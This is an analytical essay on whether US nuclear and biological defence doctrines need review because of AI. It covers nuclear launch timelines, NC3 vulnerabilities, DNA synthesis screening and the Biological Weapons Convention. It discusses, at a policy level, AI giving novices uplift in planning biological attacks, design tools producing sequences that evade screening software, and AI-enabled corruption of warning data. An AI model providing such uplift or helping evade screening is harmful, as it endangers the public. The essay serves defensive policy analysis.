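# Reviewing nuclear and biological defence doctrine for the effects of AI

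## What nuclear and biological defence doctrines say, and where AI touches them

Nuclear doctrine sets out how a state plans to deter a nuclear attack and what it would do if deterrence failed. Biological defence doctrine sets out how a state plans to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks of disease, whether natural or caused by a laboratory accident or an enemy. Nuclear doctrine took shape in the Cold War around the fear of a surprise missile attack, and much of it still reflects that fear. Biological defence doctrine is broader and involves many more institutions. Governments wrote many of the documents now in force before today's artificial intelligence (AI) existed. The United States publishes more of this material than any other state, so most of what outsiders know about such doctrine comes from American sources.

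### Doctrine, strategy, posture and plan

Doctrine is a state's official statement of what its forces and agencies are for, and how and when it would use them. The American armed forces also use the word more narrowly, for the numbered publications that guide commanders. The one for nuclear operations is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020), which replaced a 2019 edition. The earlier edition appeared briefly on a Pentagon website before officials withdrew it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Sees “Increased Potential” for Nuclear Conflict*. The chiefs give nuclear forces four roles: deterring nuclear and non-nuclear attack, reassuring allies, achieving American objectives if deterrence fails, and hedging against an uncertain future. They call the text official advice and leave the final judgement to the commander.

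The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) sets five goals and lists actions under each one, with a lead agency and supporting agencies for every action.

Posture means the forces a state has and how ready they are. A posture review is a government study that checks doctrine, forces and plans against the threat and revises them. The United States published Nuclear Posture Reviews in 2010, 2018 and 2022. The Department of Defense has also produced a Biodefense Posture Review. According to HDIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, it assesses biological threats through 2035 and outlines reforms to meet them.

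Plans are the most specific of these documents and usually the most secret. *USSTRATCOM OPLAN 8010-12, Strategic Deterrence and Force Employment* (2012) is a rare plan that outsiders can read in part, because U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, later declassified some paragraphs. The plan names Russia and China as global threats and says that national leaders need accurate information, and an understanding of what it means, to decide in time. It adds that a timely decision need not be a quick one.

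According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, the president issues guidance, the secretary of defense expands on it, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turns it into instructions for commanders, and the commanders write plans. A review can start this process. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study of American launch authority, reports that after the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review the secretary of defense recommended new presidential guidance to match it. Between reviews, planners keep the strike options current, for instance by deleting missile silos from the target list if Russia dismantles them.

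### Deterrence and the second-strike force

Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening serious harm in return, while deterrence by denial does so by making the attack unlikely to achieve its aim. The Joint Chiefs' JP 3-72 uses both ideas and adds a third, encouraging restraint, which U.S. Strategic Command explains as convincing an adversary that holding back will lead to an acceptable outcome.

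Nuclear deterrence rests mainly on the threat of punishment, which is not credible if a first strike can destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. The second-strike force consists of the weapons that planners expect to survive a first strike and be available for retaliation. The United States spreads its long-range weapons across three kinds of launcher, called the triad. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sit in silos at fixed, known locations and can be fired within minutes. Submarines carry missiles at sea, where an enemy has trouble finding them. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis.

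Survival enters the planners' arithmetic directly. The Department of Defense gives the probability that a weapon arrives and detonates as

PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

where WSR is the reliability of the weapon system, PLS is the probability that it survives an enemy strike before launch, and PTP is the probability that it penetrates the defences. Multiplying PA by PD, the probability of the required damage on arrival, gives the damage expectancy, DE. Suppose, with invented figures, that reliability, penetration and damage each stand at 0.9. If every weapon survives, DE is about 0.73. If only one in ten survives, DE falls to about 0.07. An enemy who learned to find hidden launchers could therefore gut a deterrent without improving its own defences at all.

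### The network that carries warnings and orders

A missile that survives an attack is useless without an order to fire it. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) divides them into sensors, command posts, communication links and the nuclear forces themselves. Under what officers call the "always/never" rule, an order from the president must always get through, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without the president's authority.

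The main command post is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. STRATCOM has its own operations centre in Nebraska, and converted airliners take over if an attack destroys the buildings. According to Cortino and Murphy, at least one E-4B, the president's flying command post, is always airborne, while the Department of Defense says only that one can take off within minutes.

Law and policy add checks. A "human in the loop" requirement means that a person must make or approve a specified decision, and the United States and China endorsed a version of it for nuclear use in 2024. In its defence act for 2022, Congress ordered a fail-safe review, which is an independent examination of how nuclear weapons might go off or be fired by accident, by mistake or without authority.

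### From sensor to launch crew

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by a former missile launch officer, reconstructs the sequence the United States would follow if Russia attacked it with land-based missiles.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the rocket plume and sends the data to warning crews |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
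| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the likely targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon command post transmits the launch order |
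| 20–22 | Launch crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

People check and interpret a satellite's report before it reaches the president. The Department of Defense names four steps. In surveillance, sensors report an event. In correlation, analysts combine the reports with intelligence. In warning, crews confirm by voice with the sensor sites that their displays show something real. In assessment, the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, judges whether an attack on North America is under way. The procedure relies on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is unlikely to appear in the other.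 Knight-Boyle puts radar's first detection of an ICBM at about ten minutes after launch, so on Blair's timings the president hears the first briefing just as radar begins to report.

The president alone decides. Advisers join by telephone or video, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to a separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority. An aide carries a case containing a book of prepared strike options. To give an order, the president reads a code from a card, which proves identity but does not unlock any weapon. The command post then sends an encrypted message of about 150 characters, and the crews compare its codes with those in their safes. Knight-Boyle describes the last safeguard in the missile fields, where five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 ICBMs and each crew "votes" by turning its keys together. Two votes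 are enough to launch even if the other three crews refuse, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

The time the president would have to think is uncertain. Blair's table allows about seven minutes, the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say less than ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, estimates two to three at best. The estimates depend on how much of the half-hour before the missiles arrive is spent checking the alarm and getting the ICBMs out of their silos. Lewis, in *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, gives two minutes for the American launch process for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. An attack from submarines close to the coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, in which case the launch order, on Blair's timeline, would go out after the first warheads had landed.

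The president does not have to decide inside that window. Policy also permits "riding out" an attack and answering later with the forces that remain, which Dumbacher says in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* lowers the risk of retaliating against a false alarm. Critics of prompt launch reply that a president would still feel pressure to fire the ICBMs, because they would be lost if they stayed in their vulnerable silos. Its defenders, whose case the Congressional Research Service sets out, answer that no president is likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Much of this dispute depends on how far one trusts a person to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

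### Biological defence as a chain

Biological defence has no equivalent of the half-hour clock, because an outbreak may spread for days or weeks before anyone recognises it, and its origin can stay in dispute for years. It therefore relies on a series of measures, each meant to limit the damage when an earlier one fails. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) organise *Deterrence by Resilience* under prevention, detection, attribution, readiness and response, and resilience. The White House uses a slightly different list, which puts the search for perpetrators under response.

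Prevention means keeping dangerous pathogens, equipment and expertise away from people who would misuse them, and keeping laboratories from leaking. One safeguard is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what each customer has ordered and who the customer is. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that a White House policy of November 2026 requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy from certified suppliers that run these checks.

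Detection depends on biosurveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of data to catch outbreaks early. The data include clinic reports, wastewater samples and genetic sequences from patients and animals. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on the finding. Investigators must first determine whether there was an attack at all, a question that missile warning crews never face.

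Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs, diagnostics and protective equipment used against a biological threat. Many take months or longer to develop, test and manufacture, so governments prepare some in advance and try to shorten that time for the rest. Recovery means restoring services, supply chains and the economy. An attacker gains less if a country can treat its people and recover quickly, so medical countermeasures and recovery are a form of deterrence by denial.

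### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans and cannot verify

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Members must destroy any banned items they have and prevent anyone on their territory from doing what the convention forbids. The first article does not mention use, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits, but members have since agreed that the convention also bans use.

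The Biological Weapons Convention judges work by its purpose. A government may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but growing the same strain in the same fermenter is illegal if the aim is a weapon. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would have to infer a laboratory's purpose from its records, scale and secrecy, and the convention created no inspectorate. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats. Members exchange annual declarations about their laboratories, and a state that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention and then ran a vast secret weapons programme in breach of it.

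### Two different kinds of problem

Nuclear doctrine governs weapons the state owns, so it can set who holds the codes, how many officers turn keys and where the submarines patrol. It also addresses rivals the state can name. JP 3-72, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discusses Russia, China, North Korea and Iran individually and describes deterrence as influencing the calculations of particular leaders.

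The United States and the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention have renounced biological weapons, so their biological doctrine has no arsenal to govern. The threats it addresses may come from a hidden state programme, a small group, a careless laboratory or nature. The White House notes that several nations have pursued clandestine programmes and that terrorist groups have sought biological weapons. It also notes that about 75 percent of new or emerging infectious threats to people come from animals. Threatening retaliation cannot stop a virus from passing from animals to people, and it may do little to deter a group that expects to stay anonymous.

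Responsibility is also more concentrated in nuclear defence than in biodefence. The commander of STRATCOM has operational charge of the whole NC3 network, and only the president can order a launch. In the biodefence strategy, a single item, a joint plan for early warning of outbreaks, has two lead offices and sixteen supporting agencies and groups of agencies, from the FBI to the Department of Transportation. Much of the work also falls to states, cities, hospitals and companies that the federal government does not command. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) calls for updated national strategies and more biodefence capacity in the White House itself.

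Nuclear and biological defence doctrine overlap because one task of American nuclear forces is to deter some non-nuclear attacks, which could in principle include biological ones.

### The kinds of AI that matter

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort images or signals into categories. For example, it might estimate the probability that an infrared trace shows a missile launch. A lower alarm threshold misses fewer attacks but produces more false alarms. A large language model is an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions. It can also act as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks such as searching a network for weaknesses or running an analysis from start to finish. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data that predicts or proposes proteins, genomes or other molecules. Uplift is how much more a person can do with any of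 these systems than with their other resources alone.

The nuclear chain starts with sensors, where a classifier could help crews tell real launches from noise, but Dumbacher notes that good training data is difficult to generate. Nobody has a record of real nuclear attacks to learn from. Cortino and Murphy list among the threats to NC3 that an attacker could use AI to corrupt sensor reports or the orders sent in the other direction. They add that AI-enabled cyberattacks could harass parts of the network, and that the victim might interpret this as an attack on its capabilities and might also blame the wrong culprit. Old equipment had some protection because it was not connected to the internet. Its replacements run on internet-like networks, which give hostile agents more to attack.

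Language models could summarise intelligence for decision-makers or help them draft strike options. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Dumbacher warns that deepfakes (video, images or audio forged with AI) could spread falsehoods through the news or social media and mislead leaders in a crisis. Classifiers that search satellite or sonar data could help an enemy locate submarines and mobile launchers, which would lower PLS in the planners' formula. They could also help a defender learn which of its own launchers are easiest to find. Dumbacher says most of the current American modernisation replaces analogue equipment with digital and may not add machine learning. The likely exceptions are planning, intelligence and early warning.

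In biological defence, prevention is the most vulnerable part. Language models could help untrained people make biological weapons, and AI agents could take over parts of the work. Design tools might propose dangerous DNA sequences that, according to the US standards institute NIST, current screening software could fail to recognise. The Congressional Research Service describes autonomous laboratories that run experiments with little or no human involvement. It cautions that a design on a computer may not work, and that someone still has to make the DNA and test it. This physical work slows defenders designing drugs as well as attackers designing pathogens.

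AI could help at the same step by improving the screening software. Classifiers could detect unusual clusters of illness in hospital and wastewater data, but an attacker could feed false reports into the same systems or choose an agent that standard tests miss. Investigators could narrow the list of suspects by comparing an engineered genome with the methods of known laboratories, though a careful designer could try to remove or imitate the traces those methods leave. Defenders can use design tools most directly to develop countermeasures, since the tools already assist drug development. During recovery, models that forecast the spread of disease could help officials decide where to send scarce vaccine and which services to reopen.

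## Deciding whether to open a review and what it should cover

A government that suspects AI has made its doctrine outdated should begin with what it has already put in writing. Most of what nuclear-armed states have published about AI in nuclear doctrine amounts to a promise that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Engaging the Younger Generations*, Clarke (2026) collected the statements of seven states for the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit. The table below lists them alongside the US Army's new biodefence strategy, which Defense One's *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (2026) describes. The third column shows whether AI appears in the document's title or subject, or in the relevant passage.

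| State | Document | AI named? | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | No | A human stays "in the loop" for every action critical to the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United States | Defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Yes | AI should not compromise the principle that people carry out the president's nuclear decisions |
| United States | Report to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference, May 2026 | No | A human stays in the loop "in all cases" |
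| United States | Army biodefence strategy, September 2026 | Yes | AI is "dramatically lowering the barrier" to creating biological weapons |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Yes | Human political control of nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI the strategic systems contain |
| Britain, France, United States | Joint paper for the NPT conference, August 2022 | No | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
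| France | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | No | Recalls the joint commitment of 2022 |
| Russia | Comment to the United Nations on military AI, December 2024 | Yes | Human control of weapons that use AI is "an important constraint" |
| Russia | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | No | Human judgement plays a decisive role, under strict oversight by the top leadership |
| China | White paper on arms control, November 2025 | No | People bear ultimate responsibility, and relevant weapons systems stay under human control |
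| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | No | Nuclear decisions will remain under human control |
| Pakistan | Reply to the United Nations on military AI | Yes | Supports human control of decisions on nuclear use and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

Few of these texts are doctrine in the strict sense, though the American posture review is. Britain put its pledge in a strategy for military AI, and the other governments mostly used treaty reports and letters to the United Nations, which do not instruct the officers who write war plans. The Chinese white paper is the most definitive statement of Beijing's nuclear policy in some 20 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). In the white paper, China renewed its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first but gave only a limited explanation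 of why it is enlarging its arsenal, so outsiders cannot tell whether fear of AI-aided targeting is part of the reason.

A promise of human control also covers only a small part of the problem. A president can keep the final decision while software shapes the warning he or she receives. Promises about launch orders also do not prevent a rival from using software to hunt for submarines.

### Where the American reviews stand

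The United States did not begin a full Nuclear Posture Review in 2026. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators on 3 March that he had no plans for one because he considered President Trump's first-term declaratory policy (what a state announces about when it might use nuclear weapons) "very good". Two days later he told a House committee that the Pentagon was thinking about a nuclear strategy and would concentrate on a few problems that he could not discuss in public, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026).

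Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence and for chemical and biological defence, said on 17 March that Colby's office and STRATCOM would run a "nuclear strategy review" (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). The review would address the "two-peer problem" of deterring Russia and China at the same time. It would cover whether modernisation is fast enough, whether the planned forces are sufficient, and what additional regional options existing warheads and launchers could provide.

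By August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, had told a conference near Omaha that they would recommend more options for limited nuclear use and no change to declaratory policy, according to Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. NBC News reported that they would also play down "damage limitation", the requirement that American forces can destroy enough enemy weapons to prevent effective retaliation. The review will feed into new presidential guidance on nuclear employment, and the law requires the government to send Congress a summary of the changes 60 days before they take effect. At the end of September, Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, published testimony in which Colby said the Pentagon was increasing the president's options. The public may learn little more, since the Arms Control Association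 (2026) expects that the official description of the changes could stay muted.

None of the topics that officials have described in these accounts concerns AI. Kadlec's prepared statement, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2026), does not mention it. Correll's statement to the same hearing mentions it only in a list, alongside quantum sensors and autonomous systems, of technologies that are "reshaping the character of war". The problems Colby declined to name might include AI, but on the public record the leaders of the review acknowledge it as background and have given nobody the job of working out what it changes. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 does not fill the gap. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* calls the strategy relatively light on nuclear posture, with a new emphasis on managing escalation.

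The main biological defence document predates the activity around it. The White House issued its first National Biodefense Strategy in September 2018 (HSToday, *New National Biodefense Strategy Lays Out Steps for Agencies*) and the current one in October 2022. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council urged the White House to revise the strategy and the Pentagon to update its 2023 Biodefense Posture Review. The Pentagon had already signalled that it would update the review. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) refers to an "upcoming update" and describes a campaign against biological weapons that includes "AI-enabled attribution".

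Other parts of the government have already acted. In August, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration was reviving biosecurity work because officials feared AI-enabled attacks. The Army's strategy followed in September, and the White House's rules on buying synthetic DNA followed in November. These policies still fall under a national strategy that the White House published six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The last Nuclear Posture Review came out in the same month as that strategy.

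### Testing assumptions one at a time

It is better to review a doctrine belief by belief than to rewrite it because it is old, since an old doctrine may rest on beliefs that still hold. This means writing out each belief, assessing how AI affects it, grading the evidence and naming who must act.

Writing out an assumption precisely enough to test is harder than it looks. "Our submarines are survivable" is too vague, but people can look for evidence against "No rival can locate and track enough of our submarines at sea to prevent retaliation." The reviewer should then consider whether AI may strengthen the assumption as well as whether it may weaken it. Finally, each finding needs an office responsible for it, because otherwise it is unlikely to change anything.

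Three grades of evidence are enough. Grade A means someone has observed the effect in real operations or in a realistic test of the whole task. Grade B means experiments support it for part of the task. Grade C means the case rests on argument or analogy. The grades measure the strength of the evidence, so a very serious danger can still have a grade of C. The grades in the six examples below are provisional and based on public evidence.

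| Assumption | What AI could change | Grade | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival can find enough submarines at sea to prevent retaliation | Software could combine faint signals from many sensors | C: navies keep the decisive trials secret | Navy, STRATCOM |
| Two kinds of sensor will not raise the same false alarm | One AI system that reads both feeds could make the same error twice | C: no public case in missile warning | STRATCOM, NORAD |
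| The president can judge the advice that arrives in a crisis | AI summaries could save time or hide doubt | B: experiments with automated aids, none with leaders facing an attack | President, secretary of defense, Congress |
| Few people have the skill to make a biological weapon | AI systems could advise novices and plan the work | B: trials of planning, not of finished weapons | White House, AI companies |
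| Defences built for natural disease also work against an engineered one | Design tools could help attackers evade tests and drugs, and help defenders replace them | B: laboratory and software tests, not epidemics | Health department, Pentagon |
| Investigators can identify an attacker well enough to act | AI could fake evidence or speed up its analysis | C: largely argument | FBI, intelligence agencies |

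A review should start with the submarines. Correll told Congress that they are the most survivable part of the American nuclear force and provide 70 percent of its day-to-day capability, so a mistake about them would affect most of the deterrent. There is little public evidence on whether AI makes them easier to find. An outside panel cannot add to it, but the Navy can by hunting its own submarines with the best software it can obtain. The review should order that trial and set a date for the results before anyone rewrites the doctrine.

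The assumption about sensors shows why the wording matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that the infrared satellites and the ground radars each raise a false alarm in one of every 1,000 unusual events. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same event once in a million events. If one AI model then interprets both feeds and misreads both in one of every 10,000 events, joint false alarms become about 100 times as common, although the sensors are as different from each other as before. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, AI is already used to maintain the warhead stockpile and in some parts of NC3. A reviewer would therefore need an inventory of where AI is used and which systems share a model or training data.

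Most evidence about the president's judgement comes from studies of people doing less momentous work. Experiments on automation bias can show how a machine's advice sways its users, but they cannot reproduce the few minutes after a missile warning. The reviewer can still recommend changes to how officers label uncertainty in a briefing, but only the president and the president's staff can ensure those changes last.

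The evidence on biological skills is better and is changing faster. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. It adds that this change came within months, over successive generations of models. The grade is a B because a good plan is still some way from a working weapon. Assigning ownership is also awkward because the companies that train the models hold much of the evidence and control the safeguards.

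Nabi (2026) argues in *Biodefense Blind Spot* that AI has undermined the idea that one set of defences can serve for both natural and deliberate outbreaks. The 2022 strategy includes targets of 30 days for a specific test, 90 days for repurposed drugs and 100 days for a vaccine. Nabi objects that these targets assume a naturally evolved pathogen, while an enemy might design one to evade the tests or resist the drugs. The objection is fair, but the targets still have some value, because a laboratory that can make a vaccine in 100 days could respond to an engineered virus once someone had found and sequenced it. A review should concentrate on the time before anyone recognises the agent, because that is the weak point.

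The White House's 2022 strategy does cover the search for perpetrators, under response, so Nabi overstates the gap in writing that it contains no discussion of attribution. The harder problem is that AI could contaminate the evidence. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence a Double Edged Sword* warns that an adversary could generate false public-health data to hide where an outbreak began or to raise an alarm about one that does not exist. The Pentagon's campaign already relies on AI to help identify attackers. Officials should test that tool against forged data before basing a threat of retaliation on it.

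The grades can help officials decide what kind of review to open. Where failure would be severe, they have reason to revise doctrine now if the evidence is graded at least a B, and should commission tests with a deadline if it is still a C. On these provisional grades, AI gives stronger grounds for a full biodefence review than for a full nuclear one. For nuclear forces, it justifies secret trials and new rules for briefing the president, which would both fit within the narrower review already under way.

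### Measuring the lag

Governments revise these documents over years, as their own dates show.

| Document | Previous version | Latest version | Months between | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review | February 2018 | October 2022 | 56 | 50 months |
| National Biodefense Strategy | September 2018 | October 2022 | 49 | 50 months |
| Army biodefence strategy | March 2021 | September 2026 | 66 | 3 months |

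The Army's earlier date comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses' *The Army Biological Defense Strategy*. AI developers work on a shorter timescale. Nabi reports that several companies' models crossed internal thresholds for biological risk between December 2024 and May 2025. If we assume, for illustration, that a new generation of models arrives every six months, a document 50 months old is about eight generations behind.

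Counting model generations exaggerates the problem, however, because many new models don't affect the assumptions behind a doctrine. A more useful measure is the time between evidence against a particular assumption reaching grade B and an official changing an instruction. In DNA screening, for example, Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that AI-designed proteins could evade the software that DNA suppliers use, and the White House issued its purchasing rules 13 months later, in November 2026. That figure may understate the delay, because the rules close this gap only if certified suppliers must use software that catches redesigned sequences.

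A simple model shows how the cost of delay grows. Suppose that AI breaks an assumption at some random moment, with probability p in any given year, and that officials notice only at the next review. If reviews come d years apart and p is small, the expected time spent relying on the broken assumption in each cycle is

E ≈ p × d² / 2

A longer gap between reviews makes a break more likely and also leaves it uncorrected for longer. With an invented p of 5 percent, a review every four years leaves officials relying on a false belief for an expected five months per cycle. Yearly checks reduce that to about five weeks over the same four years. The model optimistically assumes that reviewers spot the break and that officials correct it at once.

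The harm done in those months depends on which assumption is wrong. A mistaken belief about attribution might lead a government to threaten retaliation that it could not justify carrying out. The effects of a mistaken belief about submarines could last much longer than one review cycle, because the fleet would be designed around it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States is replacing nearly all of its nuclear forces at an estimated cost of at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years. A submarine's design becomes harder to change with each year of construction.

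### A warning that came in time and one that did not

In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND, a research organisation in California, how to choose overseas bases for its bombers. The question was mainly about cost, but Albert Wohlstetter and three colleagues found that the bombers' vulnerability was a more serious problem. Bases near the Soviet Union shortened the flight to the bombers' targets, but they were also a short flight for Soviet bombers, so a surprise attack could destroy much of the American force on the ground. The team compared four ways of basing the bombers by cost and by how many aircraft were likely to survive. They favoured keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly for refuelling.

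Air Force leaders accepted the main recommendation in late 1953, and RAND issued the full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, in 1954. The Soviet Union then had only a small stock of atomic bombs, so the change came before the danger had fully developed. RAND was not solely responsible, since the bomber command was already making more use of refuelling. But its analysts went beyond the question they had been asked, and so exposed an unstated assumption that the bombers would still exist when the order came to take off. That is harder to do in a review confined to "very specific issues", as Kadlec described the present one.

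The Soviet biological weapons programme is a less reassuring precedent. Moscow expanded it in the early 1970s, as the Biological Weapons Convention was coming into being, and set up a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat to apply new genetic methods to weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American intelligence agencies suspected a breach of the convention but did not grasp the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

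For more than a decade, Western governments planned their defences against a smaller threat than the one that existed. They escaped the consequences because, as Nabi points out, the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in an operation. The error was also easier to make than the one RAND caught. Wohlstetter's team could work from bomber ranges and runway lengths, while the Soviet Union hid the facts about Biopreparat behind civilian laboratories.

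Evaluators can test a public AI model much as RAND tested a basing plan, by measuring what it does, but they cannot test a model that a hostile state trains in secret on its own pathogen data. A review should therefore record the suspicions it cannot yet prove and make a named office responsible for revisiting them. Otherwise, people may dismiss a weak signal each time it appears because it was weak the time before.

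### The case for leaving doctrine alone

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in November 2026 that armed forces absorb AI slowly. They have to buy a system, secure it and train people to use it, and nuclear forces are more cautious than most. The Minuteman III missile has been in service for more than 50 years, though it was planned to last ten. Dumbacher observes that most American modernisation may not add machine learning, which supports the same view. If a rival needs a decade to turn a laboratory result into a fleet that can hunt submarines, the ordinary cycle of reviews should be enough to catch it.

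This argument is convincing for threats that depend on a military bureaucracy. It is much weaker for biological terrorism, since a small group can subscribe to a commercial model the day it is released. It is also weak for cyberattacks on NC3, which may require only software and some skilled operators.

A hasty revision could also do harm, because rivals read doctrine as a signal. If the United States announced that AI might soon expose its submarines, Russia and China could conclude that Washington would feel pressure to fire early in a crisis, and might prepare to fire earlier themselves. The present nuclear review shows how contested such signals are even without AI. The Arms Control Association argues in *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) that dropping damage limitation would make rivals less inclined to launch in haste, but that adding options for limited nuclear use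 would raise the risk of war. Correll argues that those options would instead make an adversary less willing to use nuclear weapons in a regional conflict. Experienced people can disagree about whether a change would raise or lower the risk of war, which is a reason to do much of the work on AI in private and publish only what others need to see.

Forecasts about AI have been unreliable on timing. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told American lawmakers that AI could enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack within two to three years. In March 2025 the US National Academies concluded that design tools still lacked the understanding to create self-replicating pathogens from scratch. By September 2026 Defense One was reporting research at Stanford on using AI to produce new viruses that infect bacteria. A strategy based on either earlier judgement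 would have needed review by then. Officials can reduce the risk of a strategy becoming outdated by tying changes to events instead of dates. For instance, an instruction might take effect when a model helps untrained volunteers complete a specified laboratory task.

Mauroni (2026), a specialist in weapons of mass destruction, complains in the post *USANCA’s Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense* that officials and think tanks exaggerate biological dangers, partly because some want influence in Washington and others want funding. He says they also ignore how the government already handles biological threats and promote ideas that sound new but change nothing. He is scornful of the Army's strategy, which he says is really about preparing for pandemics, and doubts that Army leaders will invest much time or money in it.

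Controlled trials can show whether AI helps people to plan biological attacks, no matter who funds the trials, so Mauroni's suspicion of motives does not settle the question. But his complaint about empty novelty suggests a good test for any proposed revision, which is whether its sponsors can name an order, a budget line or a responsibility that would change. If they cannot, the agencies could better spend the time carrying out their existing strategy.

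Together, these objections are good reasons to avoid a sweeping public rewrite of nuclear doctrine. They are weaker against short, regular checks of particular assumptions, which would unsettle nobody and be easy to reverse. The case for waiting is weaker still in biological defence, because potential attackers can get the technology without an arms programme, and because better surveillance and vaccines would help against natural disease even if the fears about AI proved wrong.

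### One review or two

Kadlec's Pentagon position covers both nuclear deterrence and biological defence, so his office would be a natural place to run a joint review. A joint review would avoid some duplication, because the same general-purpose models can assist a hacker probing NC3 and a novice planning a biological attack, and one team of evaluators could test them for both. It would also force officials to settle questions that fall between the two fields. The 2018 and 2022 posture reviews both allowed for nuclear use in extreme circumstances after a non-nuclear strategic attack. If that could include a biological attack, the standard for attributing one is a matter for nuclear doctrine as well as forensics.

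A joint review faces substantial practical objections. Much of a nuclear review has to be secret, while a biodefence review needs hospitals, DNA suppliers and state health departments, most of whose staff have no security clearance. The two fields also change at different speeds, since screening software may need changes every few months and a submarine lasts for decades. One subject could also crowd out the other. If the Pentagon led the review, the argument over warhead numbers could easily take up most of the attention. Nabi makes a similar complaint about the 2022 biodefence strategy, arguing that spending on natural pandemics has squeezed out work against deliberate attacks.

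Separate reviews with a shared technical team would keep most of the benefits. The team would test AI models once and give the results to both groups, at the level of classification each was cleared to receive. A few cleared officials from both groups would then meet to discuss the questions they share, above all how certain the government must be about the source of a biological attack before the president considers a military response.

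The United States already has ways to review these assumptions. Colby and Correll could add a secret study of the three nuclear assumptions to their review. The Pentagon could cover the military side of the biological assumptions in its planned update of the Biodefense Posture Review, but the White House would also have to revise the national strategy, because the Pentagon does not direct civilian hospitals or DNA companies. When Congress receives the 60-day notice on nuclear guidance, members can ask whether anyone examined AI and which assumptions they tested.

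## Assessing how AI could threaten nuclear forces and command systems

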